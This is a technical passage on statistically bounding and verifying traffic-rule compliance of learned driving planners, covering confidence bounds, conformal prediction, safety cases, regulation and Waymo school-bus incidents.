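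Fine-tuning with an STL reward never reached 100% safety on the same kind of cruise-control task with the same requirement. So training with a rule reward can fall short even where a safe controller exists and a program can find it within seconds. The comparison doesn't show that ReachECO would work in traffic, where the car ahead may brake.

A different approach builds the constraint into the network. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) uses a last layer that solves a small optimisation problem at every step and only outputs controls that keep the formula satisfiable. The guarantee comes from this layer, which has to run on the vehicle. Training adjusts the constraints so that the controller satisfies the formula with a better margin.

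The method covers only part of STL. According to *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), a later version excludes "until", nested temporal operators and "or". This seriously limits its use for traffic rules, because every rule of the form "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A or B". A developer would have to switch the constraint on and off from outside the formula, and show separately that the car can still comply when the constraint switches on.

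### Comparison with current driving models

The vision-language-action model that Dagda and colleagues fine-tuned on the Highway Code has 2 billion parameters, about a million times as many as the largest controller in the STL table. Shen and Chou measured the speed of their program on a network with three layers of 96 neurons, or roughly 20,000 parameters, which is about 100,000 times smaller than the driving model. The architecture is also an obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only fairly shallow networks with simple activation functions, and that work on transformers and diffusion models has only begun. Vision-language-action models are transformers, and several of the planners trained on rules use diffusion.

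To prove that a planner stops at red lights, a developer would need a precise description of all images that show one, and faster computers would not provide it. The cruise controller in the STL table receives only five numbers, and a developer can easily give a range for each. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million numbers. A developer can define a set that lets each pixel of a particular image become slightly brighter or darker, but this set doesn't include the same junction seen from two metres further back. A set that allows every pixel any value includes images of all possible junctions, along with a vast number of images that no camera will ever record.

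A developer can still verify a small part of the system, such as a controller that uses the gap and both cars' speeds, rather than an image, to keep its distance from the car ahead. The proof would assume that the perception system measures these quantities within fixed error limits and that the car ahead never brakes harder than the maximum set in the model. The proof would not apply when another part of the planner overrides the controller.

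## What the test results allow one to claim

A test covers a limited number of drives, but a developer wants to know how the planner will behave in others. Statistical methods can bound the violation rate in new drives, provided those drives come from the same source as the tested ones.

### Zero violations

Suppose a planner goes through $n$ independent encounters with a rule and never breaks it. A planner with a true violation rate of $p$ would manage this with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

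$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,600 encounters, the bound is 0.08%, or about one violation in 1,200.

If the 3,600 cases are frames from 60 drives, the developer has effectively observed only 60 cases, and the bound weakens to 4.9% of drives. A car behind the stop line in one frame is almost certainly still there a tenth of a second later, so the second frame adds hardly any information.

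A standard correction divides the number of frames by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of frames per drive and $r$ is the correlation between frames in the same drive. With 60 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,600 frames count as about 118 independent frames, which gives a bound of 2.5%. But the correlation between violations can't be estimated from a test that had no violations, so it is safer to count drives. Even drives can depend on each other, for instance if all 60 pass through the same junction.

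Dagda and colleagues' best model had no priority violations, but that result may rest on only about 50 frames. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be 5.8% if each frame came from a different drive, and 26% if the frames came from ten drives.

### A few violations

For $k$ violations in $n$ independent encounters, the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, has an upper limit $p_U$ and a lower limit $p_L$ that solve

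$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 .$$

At the rate $p_U$, a result with $k$ or fewer violations would have a chance of only 2.5%. At $p_L$, the same is true of $k$ or more. Most statistics software computes both limits. For 1,000 encounters they are:

| Violations | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
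| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

The upper limit in the first row is 0.37%, higher than the 0.30% given by $3/n$, because the interval is two-sided and only half of its 5% error applies to the upper limit. A developer should state which of the two limits a claim is based on.

Reporting a single violation raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 0.37% to 0.56%. This small increase is better than patching the planner and repeating the same 1,000 encounters until there are no violations, because the limit would then be meaningless.

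### Comparing planners on the same scenarios

To find out whether rule training helped, the developer should run the old and the new planner through the same scenarios and look at the cases where they differ. Suppose the old planner breaks a rule in 40 of 500 scenarios and the new one in 28. These totals could come from very different results:

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old planner breaks the rule | 15 | 32 |
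| Only the new planner breaks the rule | 3 | 20 |
| Both break it | 25 | 8 |
| Neither breaks it | 457 | 440 |
| Reduction in violations, with 95% interval (points) | 2.4 (0.8 to 4.0) | 2.4 (−0.4 to 5.2) |
| Exact p-value | 0.008 | 0.13 |

The exact test, a version of McNemar's test, counts only the scenarios in which one planner did better than the other. If training had made no difference, each of these scenarios would be equally likely to favour either planner. In example A, 15 of 18 favour the new planner, which is unlikely to be chance. In example B, 32 of 52 do, which could easily be chance. In the other 20, the new planner breaks a rule that the old one kept, and the developer should replay all of them.

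This test compares two particular networks, so a claim about the training method needs several training runs with each method. Three seeds that all favour the new method are weak evidence by themselves, since this would happen by chance one time in eight if the two methods were equally good.

### Conformal prediction for robustness

A binomial bound uses only whether each run broke the rule. Conformal prediction also uses the robustness scores, so it can bound how close the next run will come to a violation. For example, a developer might drive 99 encounters with the finished planner and find that the lowest exact robustness is +0.4 metres. If these runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally probable, each has the same chance of being the worst. The next run therefore scores below all the others with a probability of at most 1%, so it keeps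 a margin of at least 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 99%.

Independent runs from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and the method needs no other assumption about how the scores are distributed. For a failure probability $\delta$ and $n$ calibration runs, the bound is the $k$-th lowest score, with

$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n+1) \rfloor .$$

With 99 runs and $\delta$ = 5%, the lower bound on the next run's score is the fifth-lowest score. For $\delta$ = 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 runs. If the lowest of the 99 scores is −0.6 metres, a bound at that score is still valid, but it only limits how badly the next run could break the rule.

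The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. An unlucky set may contain no difficult encounters, which would make its lowest score too optimistic. For one set in twenty, more than 3% of later runs will fall below the lowest score. This 3% is the $3/n$ bound again, and it is a better figure than the 99% for a fleet that will drive many times after a single calibration.

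In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use the method during a drive. A neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory, and a program computes its robustness. Calibration runs show how far predicted robustness usually exceeds the true value. If the excess is at most 0.7 metres with 95% probability, a predicted robustness of 1.5 metres means that the true value will be at least 0.8 metres with the same probability, while a prediction of 0.5 metres cannot rule out a violation. Changing the formula doesn't require retraining the predictor. They tested their algorithms on an F-16 aircraft and on a self-driving car with two different controllers, one of them trained by imitation.

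Measured coverage, the share of test runs in which such a bound held, is a binomial proportion and has sampling error. If a bound that should hold 95% of the time holds in 96 of 100 test runs, the exact confidence interval for its true coverage is 90.1% to 98.9%. This result is consistent with the theoretical 95%, but also with a true coverage of 91%.

### What makes a bound invalid

Retraining a planner makes it a new planner, and the old test results no longer apply to it. This is true even if the change seems unrelated to the rule. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported such a case to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. An older feature,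 meant to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as school buses, began to cause this behaviour after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Lawful encounters with school buses before that release, however many, would not have supported a claim about the cars' behaviour after it.

Conformal calibration also has to come after training. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), which learns formulas from data, uses a differentiable version of conformal prediction during training and applies the exact version afterwards to get its coverage guarantee.

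**A new city.** Different junctions, signs and driving habits break exchangeability. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the method to conditions that differ from the calibration data by no more than a stated amount. The difference can be measured as the largest gap between any event's probabilities under the two conditions. If this gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, a new run scores at least as high as the lowest of 99 calibration runs with a probability of at least 98.5%, and the developer needs 199 calibration runs to get back to 99%. If the gap may be one point or more, this method cannot guarantee 99% with any number of runs. The developer also has to justify the limit on the gap, which is hard without data from the new city.

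**Choosing the best of many models.** Suppose a developer trains 20 planners, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tests each in 300 encounters. Each planner has a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, so if the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Reporting a bound of 1% for that planner as if no others had been tested would be misleading. The best remedy is to test the chosen planner on a new set of encounters. Otherwise, the developer can divide the permitted 5% error by 20, which raises the bound from 1% to 2%.

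### Supporting a rate of one in 100,000

To show with 95% confidence that a planner breaks a rule less than once in 100,000 encounters, the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a violation. One violation raises the requirement to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000.

The planner's true violation rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 200,000 encounters, the planner has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a violation. At one in a million, the chance is 74%.

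A fleet can collect 300,000 encounters with a common situation. A hundred cars that each meet 50 red lights a day would need 60 days. Encounters with school buses would take longer to collect. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At 3,000 a week, collecting 300,000 would take almost two years, and the planner could not change during that time. Waymo released new driving software on 20 August 2025 and again eleven weeks later, on 5 November.

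Simulation is faster. Running at normal speed, 64 simulators would finish 300,000 encounters of 20 seconds each in about 26 hours. However, the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. If real drivers do something in one encounter out of 20,000 that makes the planner break the rule, and simulated drivers never do it, more simulation will not reveal the problem.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs by testing difficult scenes more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If a scene $x$ has probability $f(x)$ on the road and $g(x)$ in the test, the estimated violation rate is

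$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,[\text{violation in } x_i],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000, and the planner breaks the safe-distance rule in 1% of those cases. Its overall violation rate is one in 100,000. If the developer makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 10,000 simulated encounters, about 50 will contain a violation. Each violation has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need around 5 million runs to produce as many violations.

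The estimate assumes a particular frequency of hard braking and assumes that ordinary scenes contain no violations. If hard braking is three times as common as assumed, the true violation rate is also three times as high. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary scenes, so even if none contains a violation, the 95% upper bound on their violation rate is 0.06%, sixty times the overall estimate. Importance sampling can therefore measure the risk from a known danger such as hard braking precisely and still leave large uncertainty about dangers nobody has identified.

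### Using the result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires one and leaves the developer to justify the pass marks for road tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold after release. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers must set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the data and tests suit them, and monitor the component in use.

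The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum added the same requirements to two international agreements and expects them to take effect in January 2027. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

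UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. They must also show that their test environments are credible, and they must report on performance after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says that it sets no single performance threshold. According to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. An amendment proposed in June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

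None of this tells a developer whether one violation in 1,200 encounters is acceptable. The safety case has to argue for that number, and it needs several other claims besides the statistical one:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The formula matches the law and its exceptions | Legal review, and human checks of disputed cases |
| The test scenes resemble the roads where the car will drive | Comparison with recordings from those roads |
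| The planner rarely breaks the formula in such scenes | Binomial or conformal bound |
| The rest of the system does not undo this | Tests of the complete vehicle, including remote staff |
| The other claims remain true after release | Fleet monitoring, and new tests after each update |

### What fleet records add

Waymo's school-bus record shows why the last two rows matter. Waymo installed its fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that they no longer prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped. In rulebook terms, the fix corrected the relative priority of two rules. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

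Another failure followed on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the planner alone, with correct information about the bus, could not have found the Waymo failure.

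Blad reports that by late January the Austin school district had used cameras on its buses to document 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

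Neither statement gives a violation rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was much longer, so most incidents could fall in that later period even if the weekly rate had dropped. NHTSA also keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Violations can also go uncited. Waymo found the first known case of the fault, in September 2025, through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation.

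The 12 citations date from a period of about seven weeks. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would be roughly one citation per 1,800 encounters. The true violation rate was probably higher, because many violations go unrecorded and some of the encounters may have involved buses without active signals. The estimate also depends heavily on the weekly figure, which is a guess based on the word "thousands".

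Other official records have similar gaps. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints of Tesla cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road in "full self-driving" mode. That mode requires an attentive driver, so the complaints reflect how the software and driver performed together. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opens a review of a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis. It lists four reports for an estimated 1,000 vehicles but doesn't state how many school zones they drove through.

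California has created a more systematic record. Since July 2026, its police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each notice (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The department can also act without a violation rate. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026). The company then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country, after having used them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*,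 2026).

Waymo and Tesla have not disclosed most of their training methods, so these records are not evidence for or against training on traffic rules. The records do show failures that a planner test can miss, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### Wording the claim

For a planner that passed 3,600 independent encounters, a developer could write:

> We tested planner version 12, with fixed weights, in 3,600 simulated encounters with red lights. We drew the encounters independently from a collection of scenes recorded in Phoenix and used none to train or choose the planner. A separate monitor found no case in which the car crossed the stop line on red. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is below 1 in 1,200 for encounters drawn in the same way. The planner received the true colour of the light, so the result does not cover perception errors. A version with the same amount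 of extra training but no rule loss broke the rule in 18 of the same encounters. We trained one network of each kind.

The following version of the claim is too strong:

> Training on traffic rules guarantees that our planner stops at red lights. It achieved 100% compliance in 3,600 tests.

A guarantee would need a proof that covers every permitted input. A planner that runs one red light in every 2,000 would pass the same test about one time in six. The short version of the claim also omits that the test took place in a simulator, in one city, and with perfect information about the light, and it attributes the result of a single network to the training method.
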